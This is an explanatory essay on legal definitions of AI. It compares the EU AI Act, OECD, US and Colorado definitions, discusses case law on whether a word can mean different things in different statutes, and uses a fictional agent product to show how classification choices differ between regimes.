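# Should AI Systems Be Classified Differently for Different Regulatory Purposes?

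## What a legal definition of an AI system does

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the clause in a statute or regulation that sets which technology the rest of the text covers. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital program, dates the first such definition in the US Congress to 2018, although bills had mentioned AI since the 1970s. Legislators in Washington, Brussels and the American states have since written many more, with aims as different as organising military spending, stopping biased hiring software and getting early warning of dangerous models. Anyone who drafts or judges such a clause soon has to ask whether a single definition can serve all these aims or whether each needs its own category.

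These laws have to distinguish several things that people conflate in everyday speech. An AI model, such as GPT-4, consists of trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and their architecture, before anyone builds them into a product. An AI system, such as ChatGPT, is the working product or service, which combines one or more models with an interface, tools and other software. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through tools or accounts with little step-by-step human direction. For example, a travel assistant asked to get someone to Lisbon cheaply on Friday might compare the fares, pick one and pay for it. An autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi, performs a stated function without human intervention. Laws differ on which function and which human matter, so a taxi with a remote supervisor could count as autonomous under one statute and not under another.

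### Duties, authorities and ways out

The most immediate effect of a definition is to determine who has duties. The law firm CMS, in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, calls "AI system" probably the most important term in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, because it sets the Act's scope and therefore the obligations of everyone who develops, sells or uses such systems. Other definitions assign roles. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, a "provider" develops a system or model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A recruiter is therefore a deployer when using a chatbot to screen applicants, but not when using it to plan a holiday.

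How a system is used can also take it out of the Act altogether. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same image-recognition software can therefore fall inside or outside the law depending on how its buyer uses it.

Legal categories also determine which authority may act. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The digital-policy site CADE reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) that the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both the model and the system. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026)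 dates the start of that power to 2 August 2026. If the provider had built the same product on an unrelated company's model, this ground for exclusive supervision would not apply, even if the product behaved identically.

A legal definition can also leave room for evasion. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a US bill that never passed, covered computation that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". Ben Winters, writing in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, thinks this wording makes avoidance very easy because a company can describe its process as less automated than it is. That criticism seems a little harsh, since "facilitates" ought to cover a clerk who approves whatever the software suggests. Evasion is a bigger concern where a law covers only technology that replaces human judgment, as does a rule California's privacy regulator adopted in 2025. The rule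 guards against evasion by treating a decision as automated unless a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated tools in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A chatbot that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations falls outside the bill's basic definition if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. This is reasonable enough for a general chatbot whose maker cannot watch every user, but it also lets vendors partly determine how their products are classified through the terms of service they write.

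### Four purposes

One problem with a single definition is that different officials need to find out different things. Someone responsible for safety testing needs to know whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. An export-control officer needs to know whether a particular recipient may receive a particular item or access to it. A court in a liability case has to decide who pays for a harm that has already happened. A legislator concerned with welfare or legal status has to ask whether the AI itself can be harmed or can hold a legal status of its own.

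These inquiries depend on different facts. A judge deciding who should bear the cost of a mistaken hotel booking will want the contract, the logs and the customer's instructions. The model's score on a test of weapons knowledge would be almost no help. A safety tester has to assess the model before it has any customers, so the records the judge needs are no help at that stage.

### Four families of definitions

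Cavello and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws almost always adopt or adapt a definition of AI from one of four lineages, often for purposes quite different from the original one.

The oldest of these definitions comes from section 238(g) of the 2018 John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act in the US. Its five alternative descriptions of artificial intelligence range from a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", through one "designed to think or act like a human", to any set of techniques for approximating a cognitive task. Mark Dalton, who analyses the section in the handbook, says it is broad because the Department of Defense needed a common vocabulary for planning and buying, a remit for a senior official in charge of AI, and a basis for budget requests. Including too much does little harm for those purposes,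 though Dalton does warn of "AI washing", where people relabel conventional software to attract money. It is a bigger problem when a regulator borrows the same words, because the owner of any borderline spreadsheet or statistical model may then have legal duties.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act instead defines an automated decision system by what people do with its output, largely regardless of technique. The 2022 version of the bill, which its sponsors reintroduced in 2025, covers any software or process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Critics object that this would cover a spreadsheet. In the handbook, B Cavello replies that it would, and should, when someone uses the spreadsheet to make a consequential decision. The bill is limited to companies above a certain size and to "critical decisions" in areas such as education, employment and healthcare.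 The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, would enforce it. One advantage of definitions based on use is that they needed no update after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when drafters of capability-based definitions hurried to add generative AI.

The newest family of definitions, for general-purpose AI, applies to models. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which suits a tool that reads X-rays but not a model that can draft a contract, tutor a child and debug code. EU legislators therefore added a category late in the negotiations. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream products. Stan Adams points out in his handbook entry that the Commission's later guidelines never explain "competently". Similar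 American definitions include the "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the "frontier model" in a 2025 California law. EU and American regulators also use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to identify the models they worry about most.

The remaining family of definitions descends from that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental forum for economic policy. The OECD adopted its definition of an "AI system" in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The definition is part of a non-binding recommendation, and the OECD (2024) describes its modest goal as setting out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of that recommendation. Legislators have nonetheless put versions of it into binding law, including a 2020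 US federal statute, the EU AI Act and Colorado's first AI act (2024).

### The OECD and EU wording, and what narrows it

Under the current OECD definition, an AI system runs on a machine, works towards explicit or implicit objectives, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU definition is nearly the same, but its main sentence also states that the system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which the OECD puts in a separate sentence. The handbook lists the AI Act among the laws that use the 2019 wording, but the Act's "infers", "content" and "implicit" date from the 2023 revision. The 2026 amendments did not change the EU definition.

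The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, following non-binding Commission guidelines, counts seven elements in the EU definition. Several of them exclude very little. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". Autonomy rules out systems that need constant human intervention to function, according to CMS, but a system meets the requirement if its designers meant it to run with some independence, whether or not it is used that way. Nearly all software runs on a machine and produces some output. That leaves "infers" to separate AI from ordinary programs, and lawyers and engineers disagree about what it means.

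Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2023 revision, argues that the word "infer" makes the definition both too broad and too narrow. A traditional weather forecast, computed from sensor readings and the equations of physics, fits the definition, although few people would call it AI. Rule-based programs such as the early chatbot ELIZA do not "infer" in any sense she recognises, although people have long called them AI. Yet Rumman Chowdhury, in the same handbook, reads almost identical words in Colorado's 2024 act as covering rule-based systems, and the OECD itself includes knowledge-based approaches among the techniques it has in mind. Because specialists disagree, a company's lawyer cannot be sure whether the definition covers a rule-based system.

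The uncertainty causes fewer problems in practice than one might expect, because drafters seldom rely on the broad definition alone to impose duties. They add a companion term, a second defined term that narrows whom or what the law covers. In the EU AI Act, that term is "high-risk". The weather forecast may well count as an AI system, but as CMS explains, systems that pose little or no risk face only minimal requirements, and the heavy obligations start with the high-risk class.

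Colorado is an unusually clean test of how much the companion term matters, because its legislators changed the base definition and kept the companion term. The 2024 act paired the OECD-style "artificial intelligence system" with "consequential decision". On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law belongs to the automated-decision family. Its base term, "automated decision-making technology", means technology that processes personal data and computes an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. That term alone is about as broad as the one it replaced. But most of the duties apply only to "covered" technology, which someone uses to "materially influence"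 a consequential decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definitions, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, and the decision must concern one of seven domains, including employment, lending, insurance, health care and residential property.

Suppose a landlord has a program that reads and ranks messages. If it ranks applications for a flat, and the landlord relies on the ranking to choose a tenant, the program is covered. The landlord must tell applicants about it beforehand and send any rejected applicant a plain-language explanation of its role within thirty days. If the landlord uses the same program to rank repair requests from existing tenants, it probably falls under the exception for routine matters such as customer service triage, and these duties would not apply. Its status under the base definition is the same in both cases.

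Colorado's drafters have now written an AI law that leaves out the term "artificial intelligence" (National Law Review, 2026), although an early article in The Conversation held that laws and policies on AI "simply will not operate" without a definition of AI. The drafters instead defined a use of computers, which may be enough for a law about unfair refusals of jobs and flats. That definition would be a poor basis for a law about models that could help someone build a weapon, because that danger exists before anybody has made a decision about a consumer.

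### An example product

Classifying one product under each regime in turn makes these differences easier to see. The product and the company that sells it are fictional.

Pellworth, a firm with $40 million in annual revenue, sells an agent called Orrin to customers in the United States and the European Union. Orrin is built on an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Another company trained that model using 8×10^25 operations, and Pellworth trained it further using 2.5×10^25 operations before building Orrin on top of it. Orrin has a persona and a memory that persist between sessions. It makes bookings, pays for things and writes code through its customers' accounts.

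## Whether the same word must mean the same thing in every law

Suppose a state where Pellworth sells Orrin passes two laws about "AI systems", both using the OECD's definition. One requires companies to test the systems for dangerous capabilities, and the other makes sellers pay for the damage the systems cause. If a court in a damages case decides that Orrin is an AI system, must the agency in charge of testing treat it as one too? Courts and legal scholars have faced this problem for about a century in disputes over words such as "trade", "age" and "employee". Roughly, they presume that the word means the same thing in both laws, but this presumption is fairly easy to overcome.

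### Cook's warning and the vehicle in the park

Walter Wheeler Cook, an American legal scholar, warned in a 1933 article against assuming that a word has the same scope in every legal rule. He wrote that this habit has "all the tenacity of original sin and must constantly be guarded against". His article was about the difference between "substance" and "procedure". A court that hears a dispute with links to another state may have to apply that state's substantive law, but it follows its own procedure, so it has to decide whether, for example, a rule about the burden of proof is substantive or procedural. Lawyers tended to borrow the answer from other areas of law where courts had already drawn such a line. Cook thought this was a mistake, because those courts had drawn the line for other reasons. He thought the line in these disputes should depend on how much of another state's law a court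 could apply without too much inconvenience. The US Supreme Court quoted his warning in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) and called it a staple of its opinions.

On Cook's view, a law's aim sets the scope of its words, so the same word may cover different things in different laws. In 1958, the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller disagreed about whether purpose has this power even within a single rule. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. He thought it plainly covers a car, but that a judge has to settle borderline cases, such as a bicycle or a toy car, by some means other than the meaning of the word. Fuller replied with an example that looks like a clear case, in which local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is hard to tell whether the rule forbids it without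 considering what the rule is for.

Another of Fuller's examples, perhaps more useful to drafters, shows that a rule's purpose can extend it as well as narrow it. A rule makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man nods off in his seat at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another lies down on a bench with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has broken the rule as written, though it was presumably meant to keep out the man with the pillow.

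Fuller accepted that the park rule keeps out ordinary cars. He thought we can apply it to them without reflection because any likely purpose, whether quiet or pedestrian safety, would cover a noisy car. The same seems true of AI. A large chatbot will be an AI system under nearly any law that uses the term. The choice of purpose starts to matter with spreadsheets, weather forecasts and rule-based programs.

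Pierre Schlag's *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) describes how generations of legal thinkers have added their own variations on the no-vehicles rule, including ambulances, strollers and wheelchairs. The question of wheelchairs also came up in real parks. According to *Prelude to Drafting the Original ADA Bill*, from ADA Chronicles, US National Park Service officials were unsure by 1985 what to do about wheelchairs, because rangers generally kept vehicles off paths and walkways.

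### One word with two meanings in American statutes

American judges start from the canon, stated in Scalia and Garner's *Reading Law*, that a word or phrase "is presumed to bear the same meaning throughout a text". The presumption is weaker between separate statutes. In a 1924 case about a company that rented out refrigerated railway cars, the Supreme Court held that a word's meaning in one statute does not necessarily carry over to another.

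The presumption that a word has one meaning can fail even within a single statute. The usual authority for this is *Atlantic Cleaners & Dyers v. United States* (1932). In August 1928, a group of dry cleaners in Washington, DC agreed to raise their prices and divided the local shops among themselves as exclusive customers. The government sued under section 3 of the Sherman Antitrust Act, which forbids restraints of "trade or commerce" in the District of Columbia. The cleaners replied that cleaning clothes people had already bought was not trade. They also argued that the same words in section 1, which covers business between the states, could reach no further than Congress's constitutional power over commerce, and so should reach no further in section 3. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that section 1 would not cover the cleaners, but held that section 3 did. It wrote that the presumption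 "is not rigid and readily yields" where the subject matter, the conditions or the scope of legislative power differ. Congress has all the powers of a state government over the capital, so "trade" in section 3 could have its wider sense of any business carried on for profit.

This decision rested largely on the difference in power, though later courts quote it as general permission to read words in context. A similar difference could matter for AI. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, for instance, so a member state's national security law could use the EU's exact definition of an AI system and still apply to software that the AI Act cannot cover.

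*General Dynamics v. Cline* is a better test of purpose, because Congress had the same power throughout the statute. In 1997 General Dynamics and a union agreed to end health benefits for future retirees, except for current workers who were at least fifty. Some workers in their forties sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which forbids discrimination against people aged forty or over "because of such individual's age". The agreement excluded them because they were too young, and "age" can mean any number of years.

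The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act lets employers favour older workers over younger ones. Justice Souter relied on the findings and hearings behind the Act, which dealt almost entirely with the difficulties of older workers, and on the Act's minimum age of forty. He reasoned that Congress would hardly have left out everyone under forty if it had worried about unfairness to the young. "The enemy of 40 is 30, not 50", he wrote. The workers pointed out that elsewhere the Act gives employers a defence when "age" is a genuine qualification for the job, and that this defence would be pointless if the word meant only old age. Souter accepted that the word has a different sense there, and illustrated the two senses with "Age can be shown by a driver's license" and "Age has left him a shut-in".

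The decision in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007) went further, because Congress had expressly linked the two uses of the word. The Clean Air Act requires a power plant that undergoes a "modification" to use the best available technology for limiting pollution. It defines a modification as a physical or operational change that increases the amount of a pollutant the plant emits. In 1977 Congress added a permit programme for certain parts of the country, which applies to a modification "as defined in" the earlier section. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless measured the increase in kilograms per hour for the technology requirement and in tons per year for the permits.

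Between 1988 and 2000, Duke Energy replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes in its coal-fired units so that the units would last longer and could run for more of the day. A boiler that emits 100 kilograms an hour and runs for twenty hours a day after such work, instead of sixteen, would emit no more per hour but a quarter more per year. The company would therefore need a permit if emissions were measured by the year, but not if they were measured by the hour.

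An appeals court held that identical definitions required identical treatment. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a shared definition that is general enough leaves room for different readings, and that the EPA only had to stay within what the definition could reasonably mean. Justice Thomas agreed with the outcome but not with this reasoning. He argued that when Congress merely repeats a word, the new context may change its meaning, but a cross-reference makes the two definitions the same. The majority replied that Congress had linked the statutory words without necessarily fixing the details of their regulation. Congress had expressly adopted an existing EPA regulation elsewhere in the 1977 amendments, so it could have done the same here. The majority also relied on the agency's discretion to interpret the Act, an argument that carries less weight since *Loper Bright* (2024) ended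 judicial deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes.

The Court applied the same idea to a definition covering a whole statute in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). Greenhouse gases fall under the Clean Air Act's general definition of "air pollutant", and the EPA had concluded that a facility needed a permit if it emitted enough of them. But Congress had set the permit thresholds with ordinary pollutants in mind, and large office buildings and hotels emit so much carbon dioxide that they would have exceeded them. The Court held that "air pollutant" had a narrower meaning in the permit rules. It explained that the general definition only describes the substances that the EPA may consider regulating and is "not a command to regulate". The term "AI system" has a similar role in the EU AI Act.

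### "Employee" and "worker"

The closest comparison for someone drafting several AI laws is probably "employee", because many statutes attach duties to it. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which governs minimum wages and overtime, defines an employee as "any individual employed by an employer". It defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work", so a company can employ people just by letting them work. But in *Walling v. Portland Terminal Co.* (1947) the Supreme Court held that trainee railway brakemen on a short unpaid course were not employees, because they were working for their own benefit.

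The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which protects pensions, has the same circular definition of "employee" but lacks the phrase about suffering or permitting. *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company v. Darden* (1992) shows how much the missing phrase matters. Robert Darden sold insurance only for Nationwide, which enrolled him in a retirement plan for its agents. Under his contract, he would lose the benefits if he sold policies for a competitor within a year of leaving and within 25 miles of his old office. He did so, Nationwide withheld the benefits, and he sued under ERISA. The trial court ruled against him because he was an independent contractor. The appeals court was more sympathetic, reading "employee" in light of ERISA's aim of protecting people who had come to rely on a promised pension.

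The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the purpose-based test. It held that when Congress uses "employee" without a helpful definition, it presumably means the traditional common-law relationship, which depends mainly on whether the hiring party has the right to control how the work is done. The Court acknowledged that the wage law covers some people this test leaves out, and attributed the difference to that law's "suffer or permit" wording. Hollrah's paper *Nationwide v. Darden* presents the decision as a guide to the word's meaning in many other federal statutes.

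*Darden* is therefore an awkward precedent for anyone who wants courts to adjust definitions to purposes. The same person can be an employee under the wage law and a contractor under the pension law, but only because Congress included language in the wage law that it left out of the pension law. In the 1940s the Court defined "employee" by the aims of labour and social security law, and Congress responded by amending those statutes to restore the common-law test. Written definitions can also be disputed. In June 2026 Kelly asked the Supreme Court, in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, to hear an overtime claim in which the definition of "employ" is at issue. His client, Jerry Merritt, had sued a group of insurance companies over what the petition describes as an undisputed 816 hours of overtime.

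The European Court of Justice is more open about letting a word's meaning vary with its context. In *Martínez Sala v Freistaat Bayern* (1998), a Spanish woman who had lived in Germany since 1968 applied to the state of Bavaria for a child-raising allowance. She had worked in various jobs until 1986 and for about six weeks in 1989, and then lived on social assistance. Bavaria refused because she was not German and had no current residence permit, only papers showing she had applied to extend her old one. One question was whether she still counted as a worker, since workers from other member states were entitled to the same benefits as Germans.

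The Court replied that "there is no single definition of worker in Community law" because the definition varies with the area of law. Under the rules on free movement, a worker is someone who performs services for and under the direction of another person, for pay, over a certain period. People who are genuinely looking for work count too. Under the rules that coordinate social security, a worker is anyone insured against even one risk through a relevant scheme, whether or not they have a job. Each test suits its setting quite well, since free movement is about people who take or seek jobs abroad, while a social security authority needs to know who belongs to which scheme.

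The Court left the German judges to decide whether Martínez Sala met either test. Its statement about "worker" is a clear account of its approach, but her claim did not depend on it, because the Court also held that Germany could not require her, as an EU citizen living there lawfully, to produce a permit that Germans did not need.

There are still limits on how the word may be defined. Komendova and Horecky explain in *The Notion of Worker for the Purpose of EU Social Policy* that "worker" has its own EU meaning in that field, which must not vary with national law. Otherwise a government could narrow a right under EU law by redefining who holds it. Menegatti argues in *Taking EU Labour Law beyond the Employment Contract* that the Court has gone further and built a common European concept of worker, starting from the free movement cases. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working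 conditions, says that the remaining differences between definitions reflect specific policy objectives. A word's meaning may therefore vary between areas of law but stay the same across countries, which is roughly what a company selling one AI product across Europe would want.

### Disputed purposes and stable words

A judge can read a word by its purpose only if the purpose is reasonably clear. In *Cline* the justices had the same statute and hearings to go on and still disagreed. One of the Act's sponsors, Senator Yarborough, had told the Senate that age could not be a factor in hiring "whichever way [the] decision went". Souter dismissed this as a single remark against a mass of contrary evidence. Justice Thomas, in dissent, also had a sensible explanation for the minimum age of forty: younger people who lose a job unfairly can find another more easily.

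Thomas's best argument concerned Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. The debates on race in that law were just as one-sided, focusing on discrimination against Black Americans, yet the Court had held in 1976 that white workers could sue too. Dorf (2004) notes that age discrimination law therefore protects in only one direction, while the laws on race and sex discrimination protect in both. Souter replied that people ordinarily use "age" in both a narrow and a general sense, whereas "race" and "sex" need another word to narrow them. That is a decent answer, but it relies on how people talk and doesn't depend on the law's purpose.

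A year later the two statutes came up together again in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), in which older police officers challenged a pay plan that gave larger raises to newer colleagues. The relevant section of the age discrimination act matched one in Title VII word for word, except that "age" replaced race, sex and the other grounds. This time four justices began by presuming that the matching words meant the same thing because the statutes had similar purposes, although purpose had been one reason for reading the two laws differently the year before. The Court held that workers could sue over a policy's unequal effects under the age law, as they could under Title VII, but the officers lost their case.

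Many statutes also have more than one purpose. The age discrimination act lists three, and one of them, helping employers and workers solve problems that age causes at work, is different from forbidding discrimination. Multiple purposes are a bigger problem in Article 1 of the EU AI Act, which aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights but also for the uptake of AI and support for innovation. A judge deciding whether a rule-based program "infers" its outputs could cite the first group of aims for a broad reading and the second for a narrow one.

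Textualists, who give priority to the ordinary meaning of the enacted words, object that this makes law hard to follow. People have to obey statutes before any judge has interpreted them, and most will never look at the committee hearings. *Polysemy and the Law* (2023) discusses the case of John Yates, a fisherman who had undersized fish thrown overboard after an inspector found them on his boat. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying a "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. In 2015, four justices accepted that a fish is both tangible and an object, but concluded that it was not a "tangible object" under this law, which Congress had passed after a series of accounting scandals. The narrow reading helped Yates, but a reader who took the words at face value would have got the law wrong, and in another case that could mean going to prison for something the text did not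 seem to cover.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida's *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* found that people use both a rule's text and its purpose to decide whether someone has broken it, and that text has more influence overall. Moral purposes affected their interpretations when conditions favoured a quick judgment, but they followed the text more closely when conditions encouraged analysis. These findings give textualists some support, since compliance lawyers read slowly and carefully, but they also suggest that readers are unlikely to ignore purpose altogether.

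Legislators need predictability as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* notes that the Supreme Court wants Congress to be able to legislate against "a background of clear interpretive rules", but adds that courts have no single systematic method. In practice, the camps may differ less than the theory suggests. Scalia, the best-known textualist on the Court, joined the *Duke Energy* opinion in full and wrote the *Utility Air* opinion. Textualists accept that context can change a word's meaning. Their main objection is to judges inferring the change from a general account of what Congress was trying to achieve.

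### What courts may do and what legislators should do

Legislators can avoid much of this trouble by writing the difference into the text, as they did for the park rangers' problem. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, the federal wilderness law does not prohibit wheelchairs in wilderness areas for people whose disabilities require them. For this purpose, the Act defines a wheelchair as a device designed solely for a mobility-impaired person to get around and suitable for indoor use. The exception does not cover motorbikes, and a ranger can apply it without deciding what "vehicle" means.

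The social security rules in *Martínez Sala* similarly included an annex that narrowed "employed person" for claims to German family benefits under one chapter of the regulation. The European Court of Justice refused to extend this restriction to Martínez Sala because her situation did not fall under that chapter. A drafter can thus narrow a general definition for one purpose and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

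The cases strongly support the claim that courts may read the same word differently in two laws, but they give much less support to the claim that legislators should define it differently in each. Cook did not separate these claims when he warned against assuming that a word "has and should have" the same scope everywhere. If anything, flexible courts make separate definitions less necessary, because a judge can repair some of the damage from a badly chosen common one. Legislators often do write separate definitions, as they have with "animal", but that does not prove they were right to do so.

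There can also be good reasons for uniformity when purposes differ. The Court in *Duke Energy* discussed an earlier case, *Rowan Cos. v. United States* (1981), about an employer that provided meals and lodging to workers on offshore oil rigs. The tax authorities did not count these as "wages" for income tax withholding, but did count them for the taxes that fund social security and unemployment benefits. The Court in *Rowan* required a single meaning, even though income tax and social insurance are different things, because Congress had wanted a simple system that employers could administer easily. Congress later amended the law so that an exclusion from wages for income tax would not automatically apply to social security tax. The Court's reading of the earlier text was reasonable, but Congress was free to decide that avoiding its result mattered more than simplicity.

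Borrowing a definition also raises a timing problem. President Biden's 2023 order on AI took its definition of artificial intelligence from the 2020 federal statute by cross-reference. If Congress had amended the statute while the order was in force, it would have been unclear whether the order's definition changed too. Traditionally, courts often took a reference to a specific law to mean its text at the time the reference was made, so later amendments made no difference. Hartnett (2025) argues that this no longer makes sense, because interpretation should match how people who write and read laws ordinarily understand them. As long as lawyers disagree about this, a drafter who borrows a definition should state whether later amendments apply.

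A court that followed *Duke Energy* could find that Orrin is an AI system under the state law on damages but not under the one on testing. Pellworth wouldn't know until the court ruled, and might meanwhile pay for unnecessary tests or skip required ones. If the legislators want to require tests only for models that could cause a catastrophe, they can keep the common definition and state that limit in the testing law.

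## Choosing what to classify and testing the draft

Legislators worried about a catastrophe must choose what to classify before they write any definition that limits who has to run tests. They could classify Pellworth, the model underneath Orrin, Orrin itself, the jobs customers give it, or harmful acts, whatever technology is used. This choice largely determines whose records an inspector will need and how a company might try to avoid the law.

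| What the law regulates | What it captures | Who can check | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | An organisation with enough money or staff to carry out duties | Auditors and tax authorities, from its accounts | Move the work to a smaller affiliate |
| Model | Abilities that pass into every product built on it | The developer, which holds the training records; outsiders with access can test its behaviour | Reach the same ability by a route the law does not measure, such as more computation at the time of answering |
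| System | The product people meet, with its tools, instructions and filters | The seller, or an inspector who can examine the product | Divide it among several firms, or describe it as ordinary software |
| Use | The decision or activity in which people may come to harm | The organisation using the product; the person affected often cannot tell | Describe the software's part in the decision as minor, or forbid the use on paper and ignore what customers do |
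| Conduct | A harmful act, with or without AI | A court, usually afterwards | Hide the act, or blame someone else for it |

The rows are ordered roughly by when officials or courts can apply them, from earliest to latest. An official can identify a large company before it trains anything, which is why some safety-testing laws use revenue as a trigger. A court judging conduct normally has to wait for something to go wrong, but then has much better evidence about the harm. Laws can also combine rows. For example, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decision-making (SB 26-189) covers a kind of system only when someone uses it for certain purposes.

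### Where a model ends and a system begins

The EU AI Act gives suppliers of models different duties from suppliers of systems. It defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model" on its own, so a firm that changes someone else's product may not know whether it has changed a model or a system.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for a usable boundary between the two in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 37 academic papers, selected from 896 search results. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and similar terms but only 43 of models. They trace much of the confusion to the OECD. In 2019 its experts used "model" for a representation of the system's surroundings, such as a robot's map of a room. In a 2024 memorandum, the OECD used the word for a component that turns inputs into outputs, but kept the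 older sense elsewhere in the same document. The older sense doesn't fit chatbots well, because it is hard to say what a large language model represents once its developer has trained it to be a helpful assistant.

Their proposal limits the model to its trained parameters and architecture, and leaves the interface, the configuration and any other components to the wider system. A component belongs to the model if it is a lasting part of the system and consists of trained parameters, as the model's weights do. A database that the system searches before answering is a lasting part of the system but does not consist of trained parameters, so it is not part of the model. Standing instructions about how a chatbot should behave also fall outside the model. An adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains and attaches to an existing model, is part of the model because it cannot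 work alone.

On this test, Pellworth changed the model by training it further, and built a system by adding the memory and the connections to customers' accounts. Orrin's persona is part of the model if Pellworth trained it into the parameters, but not if Pellworth wrote it as an instruction. Customers might never notice the difference, but it affects who can change the persona and how. Sun and colleagues think the boundary between model and system is useful only so far as it follows real divisions of control like this one.

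A criminal case in Shanghai depended on a similar division. In September 2025, a court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's model and argued that the ability to write sexual content came with that model. The court focused on what they had added, including their instructions to the model and their safety settings. Sun and colleagues say their definitions would lead to the same conclusion. That is probably right, but the court reached it without those definitions, and the developers' choices seem to have mattered more than the name of the component they changed.

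The boundary can also determine what a remedy covers. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces and converted them into numerical codes that its software could search. A US settlement barred it from giving most private companies access to the database, but left it free to sell the recognition algorithm separately.

When a technically sound definition is too narrow for a law's aims, Sun and colleagues advise legislators to widen the law's scope with an explicit provision and leave the technical term alone. For example, a law about software with a large influence on society might need to cover recommendation systems that contain no identifiable AI model. Its drafters would state that the law also applies to recommendation systems rather than stretch the word "model" to cover them. If no existing term fits, they can coin one. This seems like good advice because engineers can keep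 reading "model" in its usual sense, and nobody can carry a stretched meaning into another law by cross-reference.

It assumes that engineers agree on what the term means, but the survey suggests they often don't. The proposed test may also count a safety filter with trained parameters as part of a model, although the paper elsewhere treats output filters as parts of the system. And it leaves open whether an agent's tools belong to the system, which matters a great deal for a product like Orrin.

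Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 law review article, thinks it may be impossible to say where a system ends. He imagines an app for hiring outdoor workers that uses a weather app's forecast to estimate how many to hire. The EU classifies recruitment as a high-risk use. If the two apps form one system, he argues, the law on high-risk AI could cover a weather app whose makers have never heard of the hiring app. The concern is a little weaker than it sounds, because the AI Act puts its main duties on whoever brings the hiring system to market. But that company would still have to work out how much of other people's software to document.

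### Classification by use

Under the AI Act, a system can become high-risk through its connection to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. Weitzel follows the Act's reference to marine equipment and finds that it leads to international maritime conventions. He doubts that a technology developer would read them, though a developer who doesn't sell to shipyards presumably doesn't need to.

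The other route is a list of uses in an annex, including marking exams, assessing creditworthiness, evaluating job applicants, pricing life insurance and dispatching emergency services. Software meant to influence how people vote is on the list, but a program that schedules a campaign's volunteers is not. The Act exempts systems with a listed use from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. The provider makes the initial assessment itself and could easily be too optimistic.

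The EU's test depends mainly on what the provider intends the system for, so an inspector can start from the instructions and advertising before anyone has used it. Colorado's test of whether an output "materially influences" a decision follows the risk more closely but is harder to check. Two letting agents might buy the same ranking software, with one following its rankings and the other glancing at them before reading every application. The vendor may not know which agent relies on the rankings, and a rejected applicant won't know whether theirs did.

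General-purpose agents are hard to classify under either test. A customer might use Orrin to book hotels on Monday and to sort two hundred job applications on Tuesday. Under the AI Act, anyone who repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. That is reasonable in principle, but a small shop owner who types the request is unlikely to know they have taken on those duties. Classification by use also works badly for dangers that come from a model's capabilities, because someone who wants help with a weapon will not declare that purpose.

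### Grading a real definition

After choosing what to regulate, a drafter needs to test the wording. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) derives six requirements from EU law, US law and good legislative practice. He later revised the paper to cover the Commission's 2021 proposal.

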